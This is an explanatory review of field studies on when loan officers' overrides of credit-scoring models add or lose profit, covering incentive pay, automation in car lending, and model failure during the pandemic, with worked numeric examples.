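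A loan officer has good reason to depart from the score when she knows something that predicts repayment and that the score doesn't already reflect, and she gives it the right weight. For example, if a café's income fell because of a burst pipe, that suggests the income will recover. If she learns that the owner coaches a children's football team, she may like him more, but she needs evidence that coaches repay more often before she counts it in his favor.

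The loan officer can easily count a fact twice. If the model already includes April's deposits, its score accounts for the café's recovery, and she shouldn't adjust for it again. The 20% default rate also includes businesses that had a good excuse. If nearly every owner with a bad month blames a burst pipe, hearing about one should barely change her estimate. The invoice should change it more, because an owner whose customers have left is less likely to have one.

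The loan officer's mistakes can cancel out these gains. Out of ten businesses with a drop like the café's, three have a temporary cause, and lending to them earns the bank $1,356 in total. If she also believes two of the other seven owners and approves their loans, the bank loses $1,416 on those two and would have done better to reject all ten.

Even a true and relevant fact may not justify approval. Suppose the café owner had also missed several loan payments the year before, so that the estimated default risk was 35% instead of 20%. The burst pipe explains March but not the missed payments, so accounting for it might lower the estimate only to 18%. The officer would be right that the score was too harsh, but she should still reject the loan because 18% is above the break-even rate.

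## Do loan officers' overrides improve on a credit model's recommendations?

In several field studies, lenders saw a model's recommendation and could change it. All of the studies report that people improved the results on average, but the improvement seems to come from a minority of overrides. In the two studies with the most detailed results, the way researchers measured the improvement could also make overrides look better than they were.

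### Giving lenders more room to adjust the model

The trade-credit experiment with the slider took place on Credit2B, a platform that predicts whether a business will pay its suppliers on time. The 428 lenders were suppliers that let customers pay later without charging interest. Most used Credit2B's report to document each credit decision, and some needed a senior manager's approval to depart from the recommended credit line. Moving the slider changed the credit line in the report, so lenders could use their own judgement and still have the paperwork they needed.

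Half of the lenders got the slider at the end of November 2018 and were told to use it if they had private information about a customer. The platform didn't save the slider's movements, so Costello and colleagues inferred them from how much each customer owed. Before the experiment, the average debt differed from the recommended line by about 51%. This gap grew by 18 percentage points more (reported as 18%) for lenders with the slider than for the others, which is roughly a third of its original size. Lenders with the slider made many small cuts and a few large increases, and they moved credit towards customers with lower scores.

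The table shows how their customers' payments and credit scores changed over the next two months, compared with those of customers whose lenders didn't have the slider. Only the figures in the first two rows clearly differ from zero.

| Customers | Share of credit that became late (percentage points) | Experian credit score (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | −13.0 | +2.8 |
| Private firms without social media accounts | −17.8 | +3.9 |
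| Private firms with social media accounts | −4.5 | +1.0 |
| Firms with publicly traded shares | −1.3 | +0.4 |
| Firms with an above-average number of lenders | +24.9 | −0.8 |

The extra discretion appears to have helped mainly with private firms that had no social media accounts. A model can find little public information about these firms, so a supplier's own knowledge should be most useful there. For example, one lender had noted a rumour that a customer had fired its entire staff.

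Discretion seems to have made credit risk worse when several lenders were competing for a customer. The 25-point rise in late payment could be chance, but these customers' debts were also slightly more likely to go to a collection agency. Costello and colleagues suggest that lenders accepted this risk to win sales, because orders rose by 0.68 log points more for lenders with the slider. They describe this as 68%, but orders actually nearly doubled relative to the other group. That is surprisingly large for a slider, especially as total credit showed no clear change. The estimate is also imprecise, and the true effect could be anywhere from about 4% to more than 200%. The researchers had orders only for each lender as a whole, so they couldn't check whether the extra sales came from these contested customers.

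The results on late payment are hard to reconcile. Relative to lenders without the slider, late payment rose by 25 points among contested customers and fell by 5 points among the rest, yet it fell by 13 points among all customers. The overall change would normally lie between the changes for the two groups. The estimates for those groups are imprecise, so chance may explain the discrepancy.

A more basic problem is that the study measures whether portfolios improved after December 2018, not how good they were. Suppose a lender moves credit from customers who pay 5% of their debts late to customers who used to pay 20% late and now pay 12% late. The study would record an improvement of eight percentage points, although the lender now has more late payments. Lenders with the slider did move credit towards lower-scored customers, and some of those customers would probably have improved anyway.

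In *Technology is changing lending*, a published discussion of the experiment, Sutherland (2021) points out that the extra departures from the model were concentrated among newer customers, although lenders should have had more soft information about older ones. He considers whether the slider simply drew lenders' attention to the credit line. Costello and colleagues had already offered a different explanation in their working paper, which is that lenders investigate new customers closely and the model has little payment history for them. Both explanations are plausible, and the data can't distinguish between them.

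These figures come from the October 2019 working paper. *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), the published version, also reports lower credit risk and higher sales. Its abstract says the effects were stronger in competitive markets but does not mention that payment was worse there. Costello sat on the platform's advisory board and presented the slider to its clients before the launch. Random assignment limits how much this connection could distort the comparison, but independent researchers have not repeated the experiment.

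### When lenders can see the model's reasons

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment on loan applications that tested whether people override a model better when they know the reasons for its recommendation. Evaluators saw either limited or rich information about each applicant, with or without the model's reasons. Evaluators working with the model made better decisions than either did alone, though the size of the gain varied across the four combinations.

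In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explains that the algorithm was already highly accurate, so the gains came from the few cases in which evaluators caught its mistakes. Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons barely changed how often they disagreed with it, but made their overrides more selective. They could see when the reasons seemed to contradict each other or the facts of the case. For example, a model might recommend rejecting an applicant while listing a steady income and a clean repayment record among the main factors. Those reasons would give an evaluator grounds to suspect a mistake, which the recommendation alone would not.

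Wang and colleagues also found that people disagreed with the algorithm more when they judged applications differently from it. This difference alone didn't improve the joint decisions, and too much disagreement made them worse. In a yes-or-no decision, an override is right only if the model was wrong, so few overrides of an accurate model can be right. Suppose a model is correct for 90 of 100 applicants. An officer who overrides it ten times and is right seven times raises the number of correct decisions to 94. If she overrides it 30 times, the number falls to 80 even if she corrects all ten of the model's mistakes, because the other 20 overrides reverse correct decisions.

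According to Arizona State University, the evaluators reduced wrong rejections without a statistically significant increase in wrong approvals. That is good for applicants, but the lender also needs to know the size of any increase. With the payoffs used earlier, one extra default cancels the profit from six good borrowers who would otherwise have been rejected.

Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, report a similar experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators' decisions improved significantly when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. Lu and Zhang think the combination made evaluators stop and reconsider, which helped them notice connections in the data they had overlooked. Having enough information to check an explanation against may also have helped. Lu and Zhang worked on both experiments, so the second is only partly independent support for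 the first.

They recommend letting the model decide borderline applications and having people review applicants whose traits don't form a consistent pattern. Large lenders usually do the opposite and send borderline cases to an underwriter. This advice makes sense if the underwriter only rereads the file the model has already scored. In the earlier example, a loan with a 14% default risk loses the lender only $12 on average, so the underwriter can't add much by deciding it differently. But an officer who can phone the applicant may be most useful near the cutoff, where one new fact can change the right decision.

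### A lender that brought back its loan officers

*Rise of the Machines*, by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), found that full automation beat human underwriters on car loans. *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, by Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), studied small business lending at a Chinese company. Loan officers made the decisions until 2020, and an AI system made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. But a new cap on interest rates made it harder for the company to charge risky borrowers more, and competition pushed it towards customers for whom soft information was likely to matter more. It therefore hired experienced officers and gave them the final decision.

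The AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend approval or rejection, a credit limit, an interest rate and a term. The company then assigns the application at random to an officer, who meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who took the application. The officer can change any part of the recommendation but must write down the reasons.

The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended rejecting 61% of these loans, but the officers overrode it. The table compares the average terms.

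| | AI's recommendation | Officers' decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credit limit | CNY 126,947 | CNY 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit per loan | CNY 12,109 (estimated) | CNY 13,153 |

By this estimate, officers added an average of CNY 1,044 per loan, or about 9%, but made about 43% of loans less profitable. The largest losses were bigger than the largest gains. The calculation doesn't subtract the officers' pay.

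### What would the AI's loans have earned?

The AI's profit is an estimate because the company never made the loans on the AI's terms. Chen and colleagues assume that a borrower with a smaller credit limit would have borrowed proportionally less. In their worked example, the AI recommended a limit of CNY 100,000 at 15.8% interest, and the officer approved CNY 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower took CNY 100,000, and the company made a profit of CNY 5,933. Under the researchers' assumption, he would have borrowed CNY 50,000 with the AI's limit, which was half as large, and the company would have made CNY 3,491. The officer therefore appears to have added CNY 2,442.

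But the AI's limit would have covered everything he borrowed. If he had taken the same CNY 100,000 at the AI's higher rate, the profit would have been CNY 6,982, and the officer's decision would have cost the company CNY 1,049. Whether the override raised or lowered profit therefore depends on how much we assume he would have borrowed on the AI's terms.

To support their assumption, Chen and colleagues show that borrowers used about 0.9 yuan more for each extra yuan of credit limit. But officers presumably gave higher limits to people who wanted more money, so this doesn't show that the same person would have borrowed less with a lower limit. The researchers also try assuming that each person would have borrowed the same amount whenever the AI's limit allowed it. Under that assumption, they recheck which circumstances helped or hurt officers' results, but they don't report whether officers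 still added profit on average.

The estimate also assumes that the same people would have defaulted under the AI's terms. A smaller loan may be easier to repay, in which case the study underestimates the AI's profit. But a borrower may struggle with an 18% interest rate or go to another lender, in which case the study overestimates it. These errors could partly cancel out, but nobody knows which is larger. The officers' average advantage would disappear if the AI's true profit were 9% higher than the estimate.

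The AI's rejections cause a more serious problem, since they make up most of the sample. Chen and colleagues say the company would have lent the money to someone else, so they use the average interest rate on the previous month's loans, but they keep the rejected applicant's own repayment record. Suppose the AI rejects an applicant but suggests a limit of CNY 100,000 in case the officer disagrees. The officer approves CNY 200,000, and the company loses CNY 40,000 when the borrower defaults. The calculation assigns the AI a loss of about CNY 20,000 on a loan it advised against. If the borrower repays, the calculation assigns the AI about half the profit. Either way, it doesn't test whether the officer was right to overrule the rejection.

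The officers' extra profit came mainly from lending more. Average profit was about 9.5% of the average credit limit for the AI and 8.1% for the officers. If the estimate is right, the company might have earned even more without the officers by raising the AI's limits and keeping its interest rates, provided that borrowers accepted the terms.

The sample may also favour the officers. Chen and colleagues dropped 6,791 loans that had not fully come due, and because officers tended to approve longer terms than the AI did, some of the officers' riskier decisions may be missing. The company doesn't keep records of rejected applications, so the researchers couldn't count how many of the AI's rejections officers upheld. The company said officers rarely rejected applicants whom the AI had approved.

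Wrong approvals also cost this lender unusually little. About 16% of the loans were at least ten days late at some point, but the company generally recovered the principal. It could contact borrowers' relatives and business partners to embarrass them into paying, and China has no personal bankruptcy. A lender that loses most of the loan when a borrower defaults would have less reason to let officers overrule so many rejections.

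### When officers added or lost profit

Chen and colleagues also examined when officers did better or worse relative to the AI. The table gives the difference in officers' estimated contribution per CNY 100,000 borrowed, compared with other loans. For example, officers contributed CNY 460 more when their notes mentioned support from the borrower's family. The last two columns show the results before and after 1 July 2024, when the company changed how it evaluated officers.

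| Circumstance | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long comment from the officer | +366 | +263 | +479 |
| Comment on business prospects | +215 | +22 | +466 |
| Comment on family support | +460 | +204 | +787 |
| Comment explaining a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +440 | +404 | +483 |
| Referral from a client or acquaintance | +219 | +267 | +154 |
| Officer and borrower from the same province | −998 | −1,569 | −306 |
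| Application taken in a remote area | −596 | −884 | −203 |
| Officer behind on approvals that day | −700 | −597 | −937 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | −1,465 | −1,324 | −1,718 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already used | −481 | −353 | −737 |
| Approval at 10–11 am or 4–5 pm, the busiest hours | −233 | −1 | −603 |
| Approval close to a public holiday | −385 | −221 | −846 |

The positive results for officers' comments are consistent with officers learning something useful in the meetings. An explanation for a fall in cash flow, for example, would have helped the café owner with the burst pipe. But an officer who wants to approve a much larger loan may also write more to justify it, and the study tends to count larger loans as more profitable. When Chen and colleagues hold the amount borrowed fixed where possible, only two of the five signs of soft information still have a statistically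 detectable benefit.

The evidence on personal ties is stronger. The loss on borrowers from an officer's own province remains large when the amount borrowed is held fixed, which suggests officers gave them lower interest rates. Sales pressure also seems to have reduced officers' contribution. The company displayed their progress on a large screen, and they contributed less when their approvals that day were below the median for the same part of the day in the previous week. In remote areas, officers may have made fewer visits to check on the employees who took the applications, and those employees could have hidden unfavourable facts.

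Chen and colleagues attribute the loss on borrowers with other loans to algorithm aversion. They argue that the AI should be better at such complicated cases, so officers should have followed it more closely. One officer told them that he and his colleagues had better judgement than the model. But the loss is just as large among borrowers who never fell ten days behind, so it doesn't come mainly from officers approving people who then defaulted. The loss also falls by more than half when the amount borrowed is held fixed, so officers may simply have been more cautious about giving large credit limits to people already in debt, which the study counts as lost profit whenever the borrower repays.

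Asking for documents the AI had already used is also weak evidence of algorithm aversion, since a careful officer might want to check a suspicious bank statement. The losses during busy hours and near holidays are consistent with tired officers making worse decisions, but these effects are small and disappear when the amount borrowed is held fixed.

These circumstances, along with the month, the industry and the individual officer, explain only about 3% of the variation in officers' contributions. They may help a company decide what to watch for, but it can't use them to determine which particular overrides to reject.

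### What changed when loan quality counted

Before July 2024, the company had no formal policy for evaluating loan officers, and the officers had reason to focus on how many loans they approved. The new policy gave equal weight to the number of approvals and the default rate on loans from the previous 12 months. After the change, comments on family support and business prospects were associated with larger gains, and the losses linked to shared provinces and remote areas shrank sharply. Officers seem to have become more careful about whom they trusted.

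But the losses linked to sales pressure, busy hours and borrowers with other loans grew. Officers still had to approve many loans, and checking each one more carefully may have left them more tired. Chen and colleagues also conclude that officers relied less on the AI when their pay depended on loan quality. Caution may again explain this, since an officer who loses pay after a default has more reason to limit credit to someone who already owes money elsewhere.

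The company introduced the policy for everyone at once, so there is no comparison group. At about the same time, it separated the lending department from the one that recruited borrowers, which could also have reduced the pressure to approve bad loans. The study doesn't report whether officers' average contribution rose or fell after the change, so we can't tell whether the policy helped overall.

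### Could a model learn to make the same adjustments?

If managers adjust a score predictably, a bank might be able to automate their adjustments. In *Managers versus Machines*, Harding and Vasconcelos (2022) tested this with 37,449 credit ratings of business customers at a large US bank. A scorecard first rated each customer's risk from 1 to 15, and a manager then set the final rating. Managers often changed the scorecard's rating, usually towards higher risk.

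Machine-learning models predicted the managers' final ratings with more than 95% accuracy. The models relied mostly on financial data and less on qualitative information, such as the quality of a customer's management. This suggests that managers were largely giving different weights to facts the bank had already recorded. The bank had rated the average customer about eight times, which may have made the ratings easier to predict.

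A model that copies managers will also copy their mistakes. Harding and Vasconcelos chose not to judge whether the adjustments were right, partly because there were only 359 defaults. The ratings also varied depending on which manager made them, which suggests that some adjustments reflected the manager's habits as well as the customer's risk.

The few ratings that the models got wrong may also be disproportionately important. In Liu's study of Chinese loan officers, the part of their decisions that a model couldn't predict from recorded data strongly predicted repayment. A bank that automates its managers' usual adjustments could therefore reproduce most of their ratings but still lose much of what they know.

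## Do credit models do better with no loan officer at all?

Software has earned lenders more than human underwriters did on US car loans, at least in ordinary economic conditions. There is less evidence on small business loans, where an officer may learn more by talking to the borrower. A study of the COVID-19 pandemic suggests that automated lending may do worse when conditions suddenly change, though there are reasons to doubt its estimates.

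### What a score added at a used-car lender

Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2009), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending*, studied a company that sold used cars on credit to people with low incomes or poor credit records. Until June 2001, the company didn't look at applicants' credit histories. Dealership staff asked about income and debts, often without recording the answers, and every buyer had to pay at least $600 down. The company then began scoring applicants, raised the minimum down payment to as much as $1,500 for the riskiest, and let those with good scores borrow more for better cars.

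The researchers compared loans from 2000 with those from the year after scoring began. Profit per loan rose by roughly $1,000, on loans that averaged about $9,000. The table shows the sources of the increase.

| Average change per loan | High-risk buyers | Low-risk buyers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Down payment | +$309 | +$234 |
| Loan payments received | +$1,021 | about +$950 |
| Money recovered after default | about +$60 | +$306 |
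| Cost of the car to the company | +$184 | +$431 |
| Profit | +$1,205 | +$1,059 |

Among high-risk applicants, the gain came from screening. Almost one in four bought a car before the company adopted credit scoring, and less than half as many did afterwards, because many couldn't afford the larger down payment. Those who could were less risky, and the default rate fell from 70% to 62%. Among low-risk applicants, defaults hardly changed, but the company earned more by lending them more, at interest rates near 30%. It also raised its markups, charging these buyers $1,125 more for cars that cost it only $431 more.

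Profit per loan overstates the benefit of the screening. The company made so many fewer high-risk loans that its profit per high-risk applicant fell slightly, before counting the cost of selling and managing each loan. After subtracting the company's rough estimate of that cost, about $1,000 per loan, profit per high-risk applicant rose by $105.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have contributed to the gains, although adjusting for the weaker local economy made the gains per loan larger. The company also kept its dealership staff. Every dealership became more profitable, but the gaps between them didn't shrink. They should have shrunk if the weak dealerships had mainly been bad at judging borrowers. Some dealerships may have been better at getting borrowers to keep paying.

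### A lottery between software and underwriters

*Rise of the Machines*, by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, tested what happens when software makes the whole decision. In 2013 a large US car lender began randomly assigning each application to an underwriter or to software that could approve it and set the terms. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to roughly 140,000 loans. Dealerships take bids from several lenders, so a higher interest rate makes a loan more profitable but also more likely to go to a competitor.

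The underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4% on the money invested, and the software's loans earned 2.7 percentage points (10.2%) more. The software's loans had interest rates about 0.44 percentage points higher and were 1.6 percentage points (6.8%) less likely to default.

The gain in total profit was probably smaller, because the software seems to have made slightly fewer loans than the underwriters. It made 48.8% of the loans in a large subsample in the online appendix to *Rise of the Machines*. If it received half the applications and its loans were of similar size, its total profit was about 5% higher than the underwriters'. That figure leaves out the underwriters' pay, and including it would favour the software.

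The underwriters worked without seeing the software's score, so they weren't overriding it. They used a guideline that sorted borrowers into tiers and set the interest rate for each tier, while the software put each borrower's figures into an equation. An equation distinguishes between credit scores of 551 and 599, which a tier running from 550 to 599 would treat alike. Some of the software's advantage may therefore have come from replacing a crude guideline, and the underwriters might have done better if they had seen the equation's result.

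### Estimating profit on unfinished loans

Only about 19,000 of the loans had reached the end of their original term when the data ended. For loans still running, Jansen and colleagues estimated profit as

Σ q<sub>d</sub> × (payments before month d + recovery) + (1 − Σ q<sub>d</sub>) × all payments − amount invested.

Here q<sub>d</sub> is the probability that the borrower defaults in month d, recovery is what the lender gets back after a default, and all future money is converted to its present value. Suppose the lender invests $10,000 and would receive $14,000 if the borrower repaid in full. There is a 25% chance that he defaults in month 20, after paying $6,000, and the lender then recovers $3,000. The expected profit is

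0.25 × $9,000 + 0.75 × $14,000 − $10,000 = $2,750,

or 27.5% of the investment. The real calculation allows for default in any month.

The researchers predicted defaults with a model trained on more than 15 years of the lender's earlier loans. Because the model used only recorded facts, it could miss what an underwriter had learned from a dealer about a borrower's future payments. That doesn't seem to explain the result, since the software led by 2.5 points on the 19,000 loans that didn't need a predicted outcome, almost the same as on the whole sample.

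### Where the software's lead was largest

The next table shows how many percentage points more profit the software's loans earned, by the borrower's credit score and debt-to-income ratio.

| Credit score | High debt | Medium debt | Low debt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 5.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Medium | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| High | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

According to the paper's abstract, underwriters and software performed similarly on low-risk, less complex loans. That seems inconsistent with the 2.6-point lead among borrowers with high scores and low debt, which is about the average lead for the whole experiment. But the lead was clearly widest among the riskiest borrowers, and it grew with loan complexity.

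Jansen and colleagues define complexity narrowly, as how far a default prediction is likely to miss the actual outcome. If a borrower has a 5% chance of default, the average miss is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5 points. At a 30% chance, it is 42 points. Risky loans therefore tend to count as complex even when nothing about the borrower is unusual. The researchers adjusted for predicted risk, but their result still doesn't show that software does well on unusual cases such as the café with the burst pipe.

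Underwriters did particularly badly near a limit on loan size. To borrow more than 125% of the car's value ($25,000 on a $20,000 car), high-risk borrowers needed an exception and had to pay a higher interest rate. In a conference discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, Sasha Indarte reported that underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly payment based on how their loans performed. This gave them a reason to seek out risky borrowers just under the limit, where they could offer a low rate and win the loan.

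Just under the limit, the software's loans had a three-year default rate about 9 points lower than the underwriters' loans. Among other loans with similar ratios, the gap was only about 1 point. The software's loans were also more profitable, by 7.5 points just under the limit and 2.3 points among the others.

Bad incentives could explain more than this one spike, since underwriters could gain from offering low rates on any loan. Indarte also asked whether complex loans were easier to manipulate. If so, the wider gap on those loans might reflect incentives as well as people's limited ability to process information. Paying the underwriters differently might have closed part of the gap without replacing anyone.

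### A model that still needed its loan officers

In Liu's study of Chinese small business loans, officers gathered useful soft information, but resizing the loans with a repayment model would have raised profit by an estimated 38% or more. The officers were weak with recorded data partly because they considered facts one at a time. A simple sum of separate effects explained 83% to 92% of the variation in their modelled decisions, but only 66% of the variation in the repayment model's predictions. The repayment model made more use of combinations of facts. For example, a borrower's education might matter in some industries and not in others.

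But Liu's simulation didn't test the model without loan officers. The lender approved about 14,000 of the roughly 32,000 applications it received each year, and the simulation changed only the sizes of loans that people had already approved. If the officers' calls had screened out dishonest applicants, a lender that stopped making them might not get the same 38%.

Liu also trained the model on loans made by the officers who were best at gathering soft information, to capture some of what they knew. The retrained model gave more weight to recorded facts that tended to accompany useful private knowledge, and it made better decisions than either the officers or the original model. The lender would still need skilled officers to produce new examples.

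A 2014 article on the World Economic Forum site was more favourable to loan officers, arguing that they added value despite their biases, even compared with an automated model that used more than 700 data points per borrower. Many lenders would not be allowed to use some of those data points, such as gender and ethnicity.

### Why a model can fail when conditions change

A credit model predicts that borrowers will repay about as often as past borrowers with similar recorded traits did. Suppose borrowers with a score of 650 have a 10% chance of default. With the earlier payoffs, each loan to them earns $220 on average. The government then lets people postpone their debt payments without damaging their credit records. Many people who would have scored 620, with an 18% chance of default, now score 650. If they make up half the borrowers at that score, the default rate rises to 14% and the lender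 loses $12 per loan on average.

A credit model can't detect a change in who defaults until enough of the new loans have gone bad, which may take a year or more. It may also give a hotel worker and a nurse the same risk score when hotels are closing. An underwriter who follows the news could react at once. The subprime failure that Rajan and colleagues studied was different, because lenders themselves had stopped gathering information that used to keep risky borrowers out.

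Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, looked for this kind of failure in US loans for new cars made between 2018 and 2022. Lenders don't choose at random which applications software decides, so she looked for credit scores at which a lender's use of software jumps. She found one such score at Nissan's finance company (720) and two at Volkswagen's (660 and 700). Borrowers with scores of 719 and 721 should be much alike, but software is more likely to have decided the loan of the borrower with 721.

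Before the pandemic, automated loans near these cutoffs defaulted about as often as others. Afterwards, they were 3.6 percentage points more likely than the others to default within one year, 9.1 points within two and 14.3 points within three.

Those estimates are very large for borrowers whose three-year default rate averages 2.7%. Crossing a cutoff during the pandemic raised the chance of an automated decision by about 5.6 percentage points, so Khoei's method in effect divides the change in defaults at the cutoff by 0.056. An estimate of 14.3 points therefore corresponds to a change of about 0.8 points in defaults at the cutoff. The method would also multiply the effect of any other difference between borrowers on either side of the cutoff by about 18.

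The estimate can't apply to automated loans in general. Software decided about a third of the loans near the cutoffs, so a gap of 14.3 points would have produced an overall default rate of 4.8% even if none of the other loans had defaulted. The effect could be real for the few borrowers whose treatment changed at the cutoff, but it is too uncertain to use as a forecast.

Khoei's second comparison gives more believable estimates. She compared lenders that automated every decision, such as Capital One and Ford Credit, with lenders that also used underwriters, such as Toyota and Honda. After the pandemic began, three-year default rates at the fully automated lenders rose by 2.6 percentage points relative to the others. The one-year difference was 1.2 percentage points and was largest among borrowers with low credit scores.

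However, these lenders served different borrowers. Before the pandemic, 2.2% of loans at the fully automated lenders defaulted within three years, compared with 8.3% at the mixed lenders. Khoei's averages also imply that loans made after the pandemic began defaulted less often than earlier ones. If government payments helped the riskiest borrowers most, defaults would have fallen more at the mixed lenders, and the automated lenders would look worse even if their models worked normally. Khoei compares borrowers with similar scores and incomes, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

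### Did underwriters choose better borrowers or lend less?

Khoei argues that underwriters saw that credit scores had become inflated and expected layoffs in the hardest-hit industries. Her data don't record their reasoning, but they show that during the pandemic, the loans people approved became smaller relative to those software approved, and covered a smaller share of the car's price. Near the cutoffs, the estimated difference in loan size was about 69%, though this estimate is as imprecise as the ones for default.

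The same person is less likely to fall behind on a $20,000 loan than on a $33,800 one, so the underwriters' lower default rate could come entirely from lending less to each borrower rather than from any skill at telling good borrowers from bad. Lending less may still have been the right response to a crisis. But lenders also charged more interest on the automated loans, and Khoei measures defaults, not profit, so we can't tell which loans earned more.

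A lender also doesn't need an underwriter to lend less. Head office could have cut the maximum loan size for everyone in April 2020 and left the software running. Khoei cites research by Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, who found that online small business lenders reduced or stopped lending that March when their models became unreliable. Lending less protects a lender from bad loans but also turns away good borrowers. To justify keeping underwriters, a lender would need evidence that they could tell good borrowers from bad ones when the model couldn't.

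The gap between automated and other loans narrowed in the third year of the pandemic. Khoei attributes this to lenders updating their models with new repayment data. If she is right, people were most useful before those data arrived.

### Sending only some applications to people

Many lenders in Khoei's data use software to decide the clear cases and refer the rest to a credit analyst. The referred cases include applications with missing or inconsistent data, such as a Social Security number that doesn't match the address. The analyst sees only part of the information behind the software's result and judges the application independently. She can phone the dealer, ask for proof of an implausible income, or approve the loan if the borrower pays more up front.

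Lenders vary widely in how often they refer loans to a person. Software decided about 84% of all the loans in the data, but people decided more than half of Nissan's.

It makes sense to refer an application with inconsistent data to a loan officer, because a phone call may resolve the inconsistency. High risk alone is a weaker reason to refer one, because underwriters in the random-assignment experiment fell furthest behind the software on the riskiest loans.

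A lender could refer applications to a loan officer based on how much the officer is likely to learn. In the café example, a bank using only the score would reject every business with a sudden drop in deposits and earn nothing from them. If calling always identified the three in ten with a temporary problem, the bank could approve those and earn an average of $452 on each. That is about $136 per call, so a call that cost $40 would be worth making.

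The Chinese lender, by contrast, sent every application to an officer after the AI made its recommendation. Reviewing every application lets officers catch problems that no referral rule covers, but it costs more and gives them many chances to overrule a correct recommendation.

A lender that keeps underwriters in case its model fails needs enough of them to take over. Khoei reports that lenders using both software and people moved only about 2.6% of their loans from software to people during the pandemic, which she blames on a shortage of trained staff. But near the Nissan and Volkswagen cutoffs, her averages imply that the automated share rose from 28% before the pandemic to about 41% afterwards.

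A lender could test whether referral works by letting the software make the final decision on a random tenth of the applications it would normally refer to analysts. The lender would then compare average profit per application between that group and the applications analysts decided, counting each rejection as zero and subtracting the analysts' pay from the second group's profit. It wouldn't need to know how the rejected applicants would have repaid, because both groups would have the same kinds of applicants. Comparing automated loans with referred ones wouldn't show whether referral works, because the software handles the easy cases.

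## How do pay, rotation and review change loan officers' judgement?

Loan officers approve riskier loans when a bank pays them for volume, and choose more carefully when they share the cost of defaults. Officers who read the same file can also differ in how risky they think the applicant is, depending on how they are paid. They report problems with their existing borrowers more accurately when a colleague may soon take over those accounts. A bank that lets officers override a score relies on their honest opinion, so a badly designed bonus can make discretion look worthless even if the officers can judge well.

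### How a bonus changes the decision

The loan in the earlier examples earns the bank $800 if the borrower repays and loses it $5,000 if he defaults. If an applicant below the cutoff has a 20% chance of default, lending to him loses the bank $360 on average. If the bank also pays its loan officer $100 for every loan she approves, even one she is certain will default, she gains $100 by overriding the score, and the bank's average loss rises to $460.

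Now suppose the bank fines her F dollars whenever one of her borrowers defaults. If an applicant's probability of default is p, her expected gain from approving him is

100 − F × p,

so she approves anyone whose risk is below 100/F. The table shows what she expects to gain from two applicants.

| Officer's pay | Applicant with 10% risk | Applicant with 20% risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 per approval, no penalty | +$100 | +$100 |
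| Same, with a $300 penalty | +$70 | +$40 |
| Same, with a $725 penalty | +$27.50 | −$45 |
| Same, with a $2,000 penalty | −$100 | −$300 |
| Bank's profit before paying her | +$220 | −$360 |

With a $725 penalty, her limit matches the bank's break-even point of 13.8%, because she gains or loses an eighth of what the bank does on the loan. She still approves the applicant who loses the bank money if the penalty is $300, and she rejects the one who would be profitable if it is $2,000.

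The size of her stake also affects how much effort she puts into finding out more. In the café example, three in ten businesses with a sudden drop in deposits had a 6% risk of default, and the rest had a 26% risk. If she earns $100 per approval with no penalty, she has no reason to phone any of them. With the $725 penalty, a call that identifies the lower-risk ones is worth about $17 to her on average. If the bank paid her $40 per approval and fined her $290 per default, the highest risk she would accept would still be 13.8%, but a call would be worth less than $7, so she wouldn't make one that took $10 worth of her time.

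Late penalties also deter less. If the loan officer thinks there is an even chance that she will leave the bank before a default can cost her anything, the expected penalty falls from $725 to $362.50. Her limit doubles to 27.6%, so she approves the 20% applicant again.

### What happened when a bank paid for volume

Agarwal and Ben-David studied a large US bank that tested a new pay scheme in 2005. The bank cut salaries by a fifth for about half its small-business loan officers in New England and added a bonus. Half of the bonus score depended on the amount they lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on how fast they decided. The other officers kept their fixed salaries.

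The bonus led officers to make 31% more loans and increased the average loan size by 15%. Borrowers were also 24% more likely to default (5.2% compared with 4.2%), which meant falling at least 90 days behind within a year. An early draft, *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2013), gave 28%, from a regression that the later paper still includes.

The bank had hoped officers would find new customers. According to the later paper's abstract, they attracted new applications, but its detailed results show no clear increase in the number or quality of applications. Officers mostly approved more of the people who were already applying and lent them more. About 17% of the bonus officers' loans were larger than the borrower had requested, compared with about 3.5% of the other officers' loans.

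The bank changed the pay of officers whose records were in one of its two personnel computer systems, rather than choosing officers at random. Both groups had received similar applications and made similar decisions in 2004, so the officers probably weren't very different to begin with.

The timing of approvals is further evidence that the bonus influenced decisions. According to the 2013 draft, officers earned no bonus in a month when they scored below 80% of their previous year's level. Each percentage point above that earned them $10.50, rising to $12.50 after 100% and $14.50 after 120%. A loan was therefore worth more to an officer who had already made many that month. Officers on the bonus were 2.9 percentage points more likely to approve an application in the second half of the month than in the first, and those later loans defaulted slightly more often. Salaried officers showed no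 such pattern.

The bank dropped the scheme after a year because defaults were higher than expected, but it may not have lost money overall. By the draft's estimate, the riskiest loans were unprofitable, since the bank charged about 10.5% interest on loans with a 25% to 30% predicted chance of default. The average loan was much safer. If the bank recovered 30% of the money on defaulted loans, interest minus losses came to about 6.7% of lending for salaried officers and 6.0% for those on the bonus.

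The bonus officers made 31% more loans, and the loans were 15% larger, so they lent about $150 for every $100 they would otherwise have lent. If the bank's funds cost 4%, its profit would have risen from $2.70 to about $3.00, before paying the bonuses. If the funds cost 6%, its profit would have fallen from $0.70 to nothing. These figures count only first-year defaults in a prosperous period, so they probably make the scheme look more profitable than it was.

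### Did officers ignore what they knew or misreport it?

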